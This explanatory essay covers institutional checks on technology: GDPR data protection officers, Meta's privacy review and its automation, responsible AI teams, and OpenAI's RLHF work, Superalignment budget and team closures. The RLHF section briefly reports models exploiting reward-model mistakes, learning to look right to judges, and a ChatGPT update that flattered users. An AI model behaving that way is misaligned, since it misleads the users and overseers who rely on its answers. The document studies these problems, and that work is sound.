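The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who may be an employee or an outside contractor. The duty applies to public bodies, and to companies whose core business involves either regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as criminal records.

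Article 38 sets out the officer's position.

- The organisation must involve the officer properly and in good time in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must give the officer the resources to do the job, including access to the data and the chance to keep up expert knowledge.
- It may not tell the officer how to carry out the tasks.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them.
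- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- The officer may have other duties, as long as they don't create a conflict of interest.

Under Article 39, the officer informs and advises the organisation, monitors whether it complies with the law, and advises on impact assessments when asked. The officer also cooperates with the national data protection authority and acts as its point of contact.

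These rules protect all three kinds of independence. The ban on instructions helps the officer choose what to examine, the rule on conflicts of interest protects the officer's judgement, and the ban on penalties protects the officer when reporting unwelcome findings.

Neither article gives the officer a veto. Suppose the company with the holiday-photograph chatbot has a data protection officer. The company must tell the officer about photo uploads early enough for the officer to influence the plans, and the officer may advise in writing that the launch would be illegal. The chief executive can still launch, but the company would be responsible for any violation, and the written advice would be damaging in an investigation.

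The officer can also consult the data protection authority, which can order a company to stop using data and impose fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Andrew Harris had no comparable body to consult at Microsoft. But going to the authority is a drastic step for an officer who depends on colleagues to hear about the next project.

German experience suggests that legal protection works best when combined with outside pressure. German law required companies to have data protection officers well before the GDPR. Bamberger and Mulligan found that officers at the leading German firms had much the same standing as their American counterparts, but had gained a good part of it recently, without a change in their legal position. Publicity, penalties and data breaches had made companies worry about their reputations. The officers also had allies in the works councils, the elected bodies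 that represent employees. In France and Spain, under the same European directive, privacy work was mostly about compliance and had less to do with business decisions.

### Dismissal and conflicting duties

The ban on dismissal has a weakness because an employer can give another reason for dismissing the officer. LH was head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, and became its data protection officer in February 2018. That July the company gave her notice, saying it would outsource both jobs. If a company must have a data protection officer, German law lets it dismiss that officer only for a cause serious enough to end the contract without notice. The lower courts held that a reorganisation did not qualify. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the EU court whether a country could protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

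In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that member states may restrict the dismissal of data protection officers more than the GDPR does, provided that a company can still remove an officer who is no longer qualified or doesn't do the job properly. The GDPR itself forbids dismissal only for reasons connected with the officer's tasks. It aims to protect the officer's functional independence, meaning the ability to do the job without fear of punishment, and does not regulate employment in general.

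Protection therefore varies from one country to another. A German company can't remove an awkward officer by reorganising, but a company elsewhere may find it easier. Chambers' *Three Months Protection Indemnity for a Dismissed DPO* describes a Belgian case in which an employer said it had dismissed its officer for professional shortcomings. The Brussels Labour Court held that the employer had to prove its reasons were unrelated to the officer's tasks. This is a sensible rule, since the employer knows its own reasons best. But a three-month indemnity might not deter a large company from dismissing a critic.

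*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) dealt with conflicts of interest. The data protection officer worked for X-FAB and several related companies and also belonged to the works council. The EU court ruled that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding why and how the company uses personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. A commentary on JD Supra compares the forbidden arrangement to people marking their own homework. Mondaq's *Dismissal of the Data Protection Officer from Office* explains that whether a post creates a conflict depends on how the company is organised, so national courts have to look at each case.

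Belgium's data protection authority had applied a similar principle in April 2020, when it fined a company €50,000 because the company's data protection officer also ran its compliance, risk management and internal audit departments. The head of a department decides how it uses personal data, so the officer would have had to check their own decisions. This conflict existed even though none of these departments sells anything and many companies would think them a natural fit with privacy.

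The rule allows some self-review, since under Article 39 the same officer is expected to advise on a project and monitor it afterwards. Microsoft's security advisers, who certified projects they had guided, might well have passed the European test, because the product team made the decisions. An officer who has spent a year improving a design may still find it hard to conclude that it is unacceptable.

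### What the officers told their regulators

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, coordinated a survey of data protection officers in 2023. Twenty-five authorities took part and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers reported that they had the necessary skills and clearly defined tasks, and that they received no instructions on how to perform those tasks.

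The Board's January 2024 report also described several problems. Some organisations had not appointed an officer although the law required one. Some officers had too few resources, had duties that conflicted with the role or did not report to top management. Others had not received all the tasks the GDPR assigns them.

The replies may make the organisations look somewhat better than they are, since the organisations were replying to authorities that could punish them. The shortage of resources is perhaps the most worrying problem because it can undo the other protections. For example, a company can let an officer choose freely what to examine but leave the officer time to examine almost nothing.

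The European Commission proposed two sets of changes to the GDPR in 2025. The first, in May, would excuse more small and medium-sized companies from keeping certain records. The second, in November, would reduce the number of data breaches companies have to report, among other changes. Neither would change Articles 38 and 39, so the officer would keep the same protection and still have no veto.

### Meta's privacy review

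In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charges that it had deceived users about their control over their personal information. The settlement also required Facebook to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before putting it into effect, and to document its decisions.

The settlement protected the people in charge of the programme, much as the GDPR protects data protection officers. Facebook had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent committee of the board, not Zuckerberg, could remove. Zuckerberg also had to certify regularly that the company was complying, and an outside assessor would check the programme. Zuckerberg could not withdraw this leadership mandate, and in that respect it is stronger than Gates's memo at Microsoft.

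In May 2023 the FTC said that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. It proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied. Meta rejected the accusations.

NPR reported in May 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, which covered privacy and other risks such as harm to children and the spread of false or violent content. Until then, human reviewers had done nearly all of this work, and product teams had needed their approval before a release.

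Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an immediate decision from an AI system. The decision identifies the risks and sets requirements, and the team confirms that it has met them before launching. Human reviewers no longer look at projects by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve a new kind of risk or whose teams ask for advice.

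Meta said it wanted to simplify decision-making. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents NPR saw suggested a wider plan, since they showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

There is a good case for automating part of the work. A rule that covers every modified product includes many trivial changes, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of them may not look closely at the next one. Software applies the same requirements each time and frees reviewers for difficult cases. It is also quick, so product teams have less reason to avoid it.

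Google's automatic checks work well for similar reasons, but they examine the code itself, whereas Meta's system relies on what the product team writes in the questionnaire. An engineer who thinks that privacy means encryption can answer every question honestly and still leave out what would have worried a reviewer. The system may then class the project as low-risk, and nobody with a broader idea of privacy will see it.

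The legal requirement still prevents Meta from abolishing the review when money is short or an executive loses interest, and each launch still leaves a record that the FTC can ask for. But a regulator can check that a review took place much more easily than how carefully anyone thought about the product. The reviewers also lose much of their influence, because a product team no longer has to persuade them before most launches.

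Meta's audits could show how much the new process misses. The company could give human reviewers a random sample of the projects the software approved, without telling them the outcome, and count the serious risks that only the reviewers noticed. Outsiders would need to see the results, since Meta has an interest in finding that the faster process works.

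## Responsible AI teams in technology companies

Responsible AI teams look for ways a company's models might treat some people unfairly, mislead users or help someone do harm. They test models, write guidance and build tools for product engineers. Most technology companies took up this work around 2018, the year Facebook started the team that came to focus on bias.

Outsiders know about these teams mostly from interviews. Researchers usually keep the companies anonymous, which probably makes staff more candid but prevents anyone from comparing their accounts with launch records.

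### A fairness metric in every experiment

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half worked at three social media companies and half at five companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Most were engineers or managers, and all had tried to influence actual products.

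The study examined whether companies had adopted ethics practices and, separately, whether those practices had changed any products. A practice might be a required review, a standard document or a shared testing tool.

Staff were often good at getting practices adopted. They would build a tool for one product, test it there and then add it to the software that every product team used. One manager had a five-year plan to work closely on 20 high-priority products while building infrastructure to extend that work to the whole company. Like Google's security libraries, these shared tools meant the team didn't have to persuade each product team separately.

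One ethics team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, the system for running experiments, but an engineer on the team said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another." Suppose a change to a social network's recommendations raises clicks by 1 percent but makes the recommendations worse for people who post in Polish. Without the metric, the engineer testing the change might see only the gain. With it, the engineer sees both results side by side but can still launch the change.

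Google's compiler check rejects unsafe code, whereas a metric only informs the person making the decision, who can disregard it. The engineer did not claim that colleagues always ignored the metric.

This is a form of decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways it can happen. In the first, a company announces a policy that has little to do with anyone's daily work, much as a school principal can announce a teaching method without being in the classroom to see whether teachers use it. In the second, staff follow the policy but don't get the intended result. The fairness metric risks the second kind, which is harder to spot because staff are following the procedures. It is also more common when results are hard to measure, as they usually are in AI ethics.

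Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a change crosses the metric's threshold and someone approves it anyway. Companies could run this test cheaply with data they already have. They should also count the changes that engineers repaired or dropped after seeing the metric, since otherwise the test would miss some of the metric's influence.

### Why measuring harm was easier than fixing it

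Measuring a model's failures demands very little of the product team, but fixing them may take engineers' time, delay a launch or remove a feature. Participants could describe at length how they found and measured problems, but many admitted knowing little about how product teams then made their decisions.

An applied scientist joined a major launch three months before release and got these instructions: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

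The same scientist's ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the ability to handle them as an exciting feature to sell. After some argument, it kept the feature but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system, where changes would cost the company less.

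Product teams also liked quick patches. Before public demonstrations of some important new products, one company introduced a blocklist, which stops a model from handling particular words or phrases. The blocklist broke other systems at the company and left the underlying problem in place. Participants at different companies said that some of the faults reported in the news after generative AI products came out were already known internally.

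As at Facebook, the benefits of a safety change were harder to measure than its drawbacks. A product manager can promise a 20 percent improvement in the main metric by the end of the quarter, while an ethics team that prevents a harm has no measurable result to report.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who had faced this problem as an intern at a company that depended on engagement. The student's team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. That required evidence linking the platform to real-world harm, and the student never saw any that was strong enough. The product stayed as it was by default, and nobody had to produce equally strong evidence that it was safe.

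Even measurement could be difficult without the product team's help. In one case, the product team didn't give ethics staff access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect the system's answers.

### Three arguments that worked

The participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had most success when they presented an ethical problem as something the company already worried about.

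Regulation was the most effective argument. Some companies had whole teams documenting models or making advertising fairer because of existing or expected laws. One participant recommended letting the legal department settle disputes, because one lawyer who says regulation requires a change can overrule any number of executives who object. An ethics team that relies on this argument gets its influence from the regulator, so the argument doesn't help it on subjects the law doesn't cover.

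The second argument was product quality. Businesses don't want to buy a chatbot that invents facts or insults their customers, so an ethics team can offer to make the product easier to sell. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them build something better. Some staff used this argument as a tactic, but many sincerely believed that an ethical product was one that worked well for everybody.

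Ethics teams also gained influence during a crisis, such as a scandal or a tense election, when managers wanted fast action and gave the teams more freedom to alter models. This extra power was temporary, but its effects could last. One engineer's team built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, which led to a broader project that continued afterwards. Facebook's election measures, by contrast, mostly ended with the emergency.

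### Minimum viable ethics

Software companies often release a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is good enough for users. Ahlawat and colleagues adapted the phrase to describe the result of the three arguments. "Minimum viable ethics" covers problems that worry lawyers, annoy many customers or threaten a scandal, and little else.

A manager who worked mainly on fairness said that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would noticeably hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

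Small groups of users did badly under this system. An engineer wanted to promote better local posts about civic life, but the product team thought such a small amount of content would not affect its main targets. Another participant had worked on explaining models' decisions to users until the team moved to legal compliance, and now felt they were doing the right thing for the company but not for the people who used its products.

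Teams also narrowed their requests before anyone had refused them. One participant, knowing that product teams usually thought about ethics at the very end, concentrated on fixes that could still be made then. That left less time to recommend more thorough remedies, such as collecting new data. This is a sensible way to get something done, and privacy staff in Waldman's account similarly saved their complaints for important disputes.

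A responsible AI team's influence is very hard to judge from the outside if the team asks only for what it expects to get. Product teams will accept most of its requests, so the company could honestly report that it follows the team's advice nine times out of ten, even if the team has stopped suggesting anything expensive. The team also gives up some of its freedom to choose what to examine, though it can still speak freely.

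### Reviews that became compulsory

The same study gives some reasons for more optimism. Several companies introduced reviews that were optional at first. Staff had to keep "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, but with support from senior leaders the reviews eventually became compulsory. The gradual start gave ethics teams time to improve the process and product teams time to get used to it.

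At companies with established reviews, senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely, asking about evaluation criteria or pointing out data that looked cherry-picked. Teams had to make essential fixes before the release but could leave slower ones for a later version. These reviews gave ethics teams more bargaining power, though product teams still usually made the final decision.

Ahlawat and colleagues concluded that support from leaders matters more for new procedures than for technical tools. In these companies, a small team could get a testing tool into wide use by offering it to engineers who found it useful, but it needed a mandate from leadership to make every product team attend a review.

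Some staff did not want to make the final decision. Many saw their main contribution as giving product teams accurate information, and thought they lacked the background to weigh everything else that goes into a product. The applied scientist who had three months to work on the launch was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but also said that product managers should decide, because a model has to be affordable and useful as well as responsible.

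There is a good argument for this division of labour. Someone has to weigh a feature's possible harms against its possible benefits, and an ethics specialist may know only one side. But the product manager isn't neutral either, because a delay counts against the manager's own targets. Ahlawat and colleagues also think some staff came to accept the arrangement because they had no hope of changing it.

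Several of the study's most vivid examples come from this one scientist, including the dispute over the generative AI feature and the product that the team couldn't test properly. Other participants described similar conflicts, so the general pattern doesn't depend on a single company, although the worst details may.

### Adding fairness questions to a privacy review

A team that has no compulsory review of its own can sometimes add its questions to another team's compulsory review. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, call this "piggybacking". They interviewed or held workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies.

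One data scientist had written a checklist to help product teams look for racial bias, but the company rejected it several times. Every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy impact assessment before launch, and the privacy team agreed to add a set of questions about fairness. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill in a new form, and colleagues in other teams began to get in touch because they also wanted to work on fairness.

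This was clever, since the data scientist in effect used a leadership mandate that belonged to another team. But the data scientist doubted that the arrangement could last and wanted leaders to give fairness work its own resources. Everyone who described attaching fairness work to privacy reviews worked at a company with more than 25,000 employees, and smaller firms may have no such review to attach the work to.

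The example also shows only that the company adopted the questions. Deng and colleagues don't report any product changing because of the answers. Waldman found that privacy assessments can turn into box-ticking, and a question about racial bias could easily do the same unless someone with enough time and expertise reads the answers.

### The wish for a veto

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. More than half worked on responsible AI alone instead of in a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most hoped that reviews would one day be compulsory before new features were released.

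The researchers then presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference and asked 13 small groups to redesign an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted a veto. They reasoned that a company should decide whether it ought to build an AI system at all before asking how to make it fair, and must stop work if the answer is no. People at many levels would hold the veto, from employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members, and no other consideration could overrule it.

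That goes well beyond an ordinary veto and could stop products that shouldn't exist at all. But if so many people could stop a project and nobody could reverse their decision, mistaken refusals would also be final. The participants had also chosen to attend a session on responsible AI and were designing a company that nobody had to run. Their proposal is therefore good evidence of what frustrated them, but poor evidence of what would work.

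Some organisations have a committee that can stop a model. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people from several industries, eight of whom described a review board for algorithms. Five of the boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead. The boards at a technology company and a government body could not.

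Eight boards are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because hospitals and financial firms already had strong regulators and were used to internal approval. In one health organisation, full approval could take more than a year, a delay that few software product teams would accept. Even these boards had trouble showing that they were effective. They could count reviews and approvals, but nobody could name a threshold for success.

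### The risk to people who object

Ethics workers without authority have to rely on goodwill, and using it up can be dangerous. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI initiatives. Interviewees said product teams were generally friendly to the idea of ethics, but tended to become less so when a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president was willing to defend the responsible AI team when it got in the way.

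One worker, whom the study calls Dave, had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. Dave left after realising that if a serious problem came to light close to a launch, Dave would have to raise it and in effect become a whistleblower, with no protection. Another worker said that openly calling for products to slow down was risky because the company's process did not provide for it.

Many interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 caused a public outcry.

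Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The intern who had to find evidence of harm had three managers in three months. An ethics worker who depends on personal relationships can suddenly lose most of them in a reorganisation, even if nobody decided to weaken the team.

The study may understate these risks, because many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of confidentiality agreements. It could also overstate them if unhappy staff were more willing to talk. A small check suggests that the teams were isolated. The researchers asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether their company had a responsible AI team, and only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team.

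In Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), Ali argued that ethics teams should have formal authority and that reviews should be compulsory at the start of a project. Some companies already held early reviews, and if a project involved a sensitive use such as criminal sentencing, the ethics team stayed involved for the rest of the project. Ali warned that product teams might still meet only the requirements they liked. Some interviewees had proposed bonuses for teams that cancel a product with a serious problem.

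Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at 10 organisations for *It is currently hodgepodge* and found that top-down arrangements, like bottom-up ones, placed burdens on staff that kept them from acting on their values.

### What 161 studies can and can't establish

Conditions have improved since the earliest of these interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers had never thought about fairness in their own work, and those who tested for it often did so after a public complaint or because one person cared. Since 2023, studies have more often described specialist jobs, regular testing and standard documents. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

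Support from the rest of the company has changed much less. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were short of people and time, and staff worried that their reviews were turning into box-checking.

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two studies included controlled experiments. Interviews are useful for learning what staff tried, what frustrated them and why they think something failed, but they can't establish that a compulsory review or a fairness tool made products safer. Companies that introduce such reviews may already have more cautious leaders or face stricter regulators, and might have released safer products anyway.

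If researchers ask similar people similar questions in 120 studies, the studies can all repeat the same bias. Most of the people who describe a lack of support wanted more of it, and product managers might describe the situation differently. Sampling might also explain the apparent progress, since later studies may have recruited more people with specialist jobs simply because more such jobs existed. One study partly avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

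Technology companies could run better tests than any of these. A company could choose half of its product teams at random for an early ethics review, give the other half the usual late one, and compare what changed before launch and what went wrong afterwards. Companies already run randomised experiments on their users every day. Until one tests its own review procedures this way and publishes the results, the case for any particular kind of review will rest mostly on the judgement of the people who work with it.

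Even the newest of the 161 studies in the review mostly describe companies as they were in 2024 or earlier, because interviews are often published a year or more after they take place.

### The Twitter and Microsoft teams

A participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said that an ethics team's work "really can be wiped out overnight". Several participants lost their jobs before or after their interviews. At one company, a senior ethics employee was laid off, and someone else was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

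Twitter eliminated its machine-learning ethics team in mass layoffs within days of Elon Musk buying the company in October 2022. In March 2023, Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team, also during a large round of layoffs, while it was hurrying to add OpenAI's models to its products. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules, but lost a team that had helped product designers apply them.

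Both companies were dismissing many other people at the time, so neither case proves that leaders wanted to silence a critic. But a team whose successes are invisible is easy to cut. Hadley and colleagues heard that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be dismissed because they looked unproductive on measures designed for people who write code. Unlike German data protection officers, the ethics teams had no legal protection against a reorganisation, and a new owner or a change of priorities was enough to end their work.

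## OpenAI's alignment researchers: a useful method and a promised budget

Alignment researchers try to make AI models do what people intend. Those at OpenAI tried both routes to influence, a useful method and a promised budget, within about two years. In January 2022 OpenAI made a training method from their research standard in its product for developers. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new alignment effort. The method remained in use after most of its best-known developers had left the company, but the team behind the new effort closed in less than a year.

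### Training a model on people's judgements

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, not to answer questions. When researchers asked it what a list in a short program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without picking one.

The remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as safety research. Paul Christiano, who joined the work at OpenAI in 2017, gives its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's behaviour and to train the model on their judgements. He expected this simple version to run into trouble, because people can't always tell good behaviour from bad, but he wanted it working so that researchers could move on to the harder problems. Most machine-learning researchers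 he talked to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive for the idea to be practical.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe applying the method to GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. **Demonstrations.** The contractors write good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
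2. **Rankings.** The model produces between four and nine answers to each request, and the contractors rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answers they will prefer.
3. **Reinforcement.** The main model answers more requests, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model gives every answer a single number. The gap between two numbers is its estimate of how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other:

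```
chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))
```

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a contractor prefers A is about 73 percent. By coincidence, the contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so the reward model was learning from rather noisy opinions.

In the third step, a model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes by producing strange answers that score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drift, meaning how far the model had moved from its behaviour after the first step:

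```
goal = score − β × drift
```

If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 3 with a drift of 1 is worth 2.9. An answer that scores 4 with a drift of 15 is worth 2.5, so training favours the first.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors chose InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples to help it follow instructions.

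The effect on safety was more mixed. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was no better without that instruction and much worse when told to be toxic. Its scores for bias did not improve. In most cases it did what the user asked even if that could cause harm.

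Part of the explanation is that the researchers put helpfulness first during training and postponed the difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. When they evaluated the finished models, they asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. This order was reasonable, and it also suited customers.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT was now the default in the API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

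The product team had to give up very little. By OpenAI's figures, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. It made the model worse at some academic tests, which the researchers called an alignment tax. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step, explaining that companies might not adopt a method that made models worse. Like Rust at Android, InstructGPT shows that a safety team can improve a product, but it doesn't show that the team can prevail in a disagreement.

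In return, the researchers got requests from real customers and could see what worked on some of the largest models in the world. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that alignment work had until then been rather abstract, relying on theory, small artificial problems or public datasets. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note by an outside researcher, recommended their paper even to people who cared only about capabilities, because a model had matched one a hundred times its size.

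The method probably helped the researchers' standing in the company too. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project, was head of alignment by 2023, when OpenAI asked him to co-lead a much larger effort with its chief scientist. But strategic contingencies theory also predicts that this advantage would fade, because the researchers had published the method and other people could use it. According to Christiano, the people who applied it to OpenAI's products had become a separate team.

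### Did RLHF help safety or speed up the business?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with human feedback and released it in November 2022. Two months later, the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. Some people who worried about AI risk concluded that safety researchers had helped start a race between AI companies.

One of them, replying to Christiano online, estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano thought the method mattered much less, because ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training it only to imitate good conversations, the first step of the method, would have had a very similar effect. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

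Both sides had little evidence. Christiano cited comparisons of an OpenAI model trained with the third step and one trained without it, which suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might have differed in other ways. The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. But the critic was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

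Christiano also expected that companies would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway. That would make the work less harmful, but a commenter objected that it would also make it less useful. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, which applies to the harm as well as the benefit. His case therefore depends on whether researchers used the extra time to study problems they couldn't have studied without RLHF. He thought they had, and he expected most of the valuable safety work to come when models were closer to being dangerous.

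Another criticism is that the safety researchers might have done more good by working on problems that no product team had yet. AI companies can't sell a model that ignores instructions, so they have a strong reason to fix that themselves. Christiano replied that it is hard to make progress on the other problems before someone has built the basic solution. He didn't defend all work called alignment, though, and said that further work on RLHF needed an argument that it addressed an important failure.

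A method that rewards whatever people like can also hide problems, because the model may learn to look right when the person judging can't tell whether it is. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* describes many problems with the method that researchers had been demonstrating for years. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users.

It is also hard to tell whether this sort of research has improved safety. Some safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. If a larger model does better on a test of truthfulness only because it knows more, a company can report progress on safety every time it trains a larger one.

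One check is to compare models of the same size that started from the same training. InstructGPT does fairly well here, since it made things up less often than the matching GPT-3 model. But its main result was that people preferred its answers. People like useful answers as well as safe ones, so a product team with no interest in safety would have wanted the same result.

### The Superalignment pledge

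OpenAI agreed that RLHF would not be enough. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so existing methods would stop working. It announced a new team, Superalignment, with four years to solve the problem. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast computing power.

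No customers were waiting for this work and no products depended on it. The team relied on a mandate from leadership, which had publicly promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute means computing power, mostly on specialised chips.) AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that this was not a small amount.

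The promise was less definite than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would have to provide 20 units over four years, but it could provide five a year, or one in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. The total would stay at 20 however much computing power the company bought later. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2025, five units would be 1 percent of that year's use. OpenAI also said in the announcement that many teams would contribute to the work, which left room to dispute whose computing counted toward the pledge.

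*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people who knew the alignment team's work. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. It had a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between those reviews, but senior staff routinely refused. One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent.

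The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the team had more ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue without more chips.

Most sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its budget. One source disagreed, saying the shortage had been there from the start.

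The sources were anonymous and mostly describing a budget they had wanted to be larger. But they agree on the main point, and Leike said something similar under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman (2024) reports that he also told his remaining colleagues he was counting on them to "ship" a change of culture.

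OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs in the company. It did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing, "a very tight feedback loop" and harmony between safety and capabilities.

This position had some support. Two years earlier, in the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues, including Leike, had called feedback from work on real products essential. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company had moved the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. But Ouyang and colleagues had also acknowledged the disadvantage that researchers who work on current models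 don't directly face the problems Superalignment was meant to work on, which appear only in superhuman models.

The closure also exposed that departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision, that he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed by it, and that he was having it changed. Even an unenforced threat could keep people quiet, and some of Kahn's sources said they stayed anonymous partly because they could lose their shares.

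### Later closures

OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person at most things. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the team's job was to think about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The team was especially worried that a few companies might come to control too much of the technology. No product team would need that finding to ship a product.

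NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* quotes Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness, as saying that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined and later became more of a "product-focused organization". The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict doesn't establish whether her description was accurate.

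In September 2024, four months after closing Superalignment, OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company closed it in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Unlike Superalignment, the team promoted the company's mission to the public and to staff, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety work than some headlines implied. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the change as part of spreading safety and mission work across research and products.

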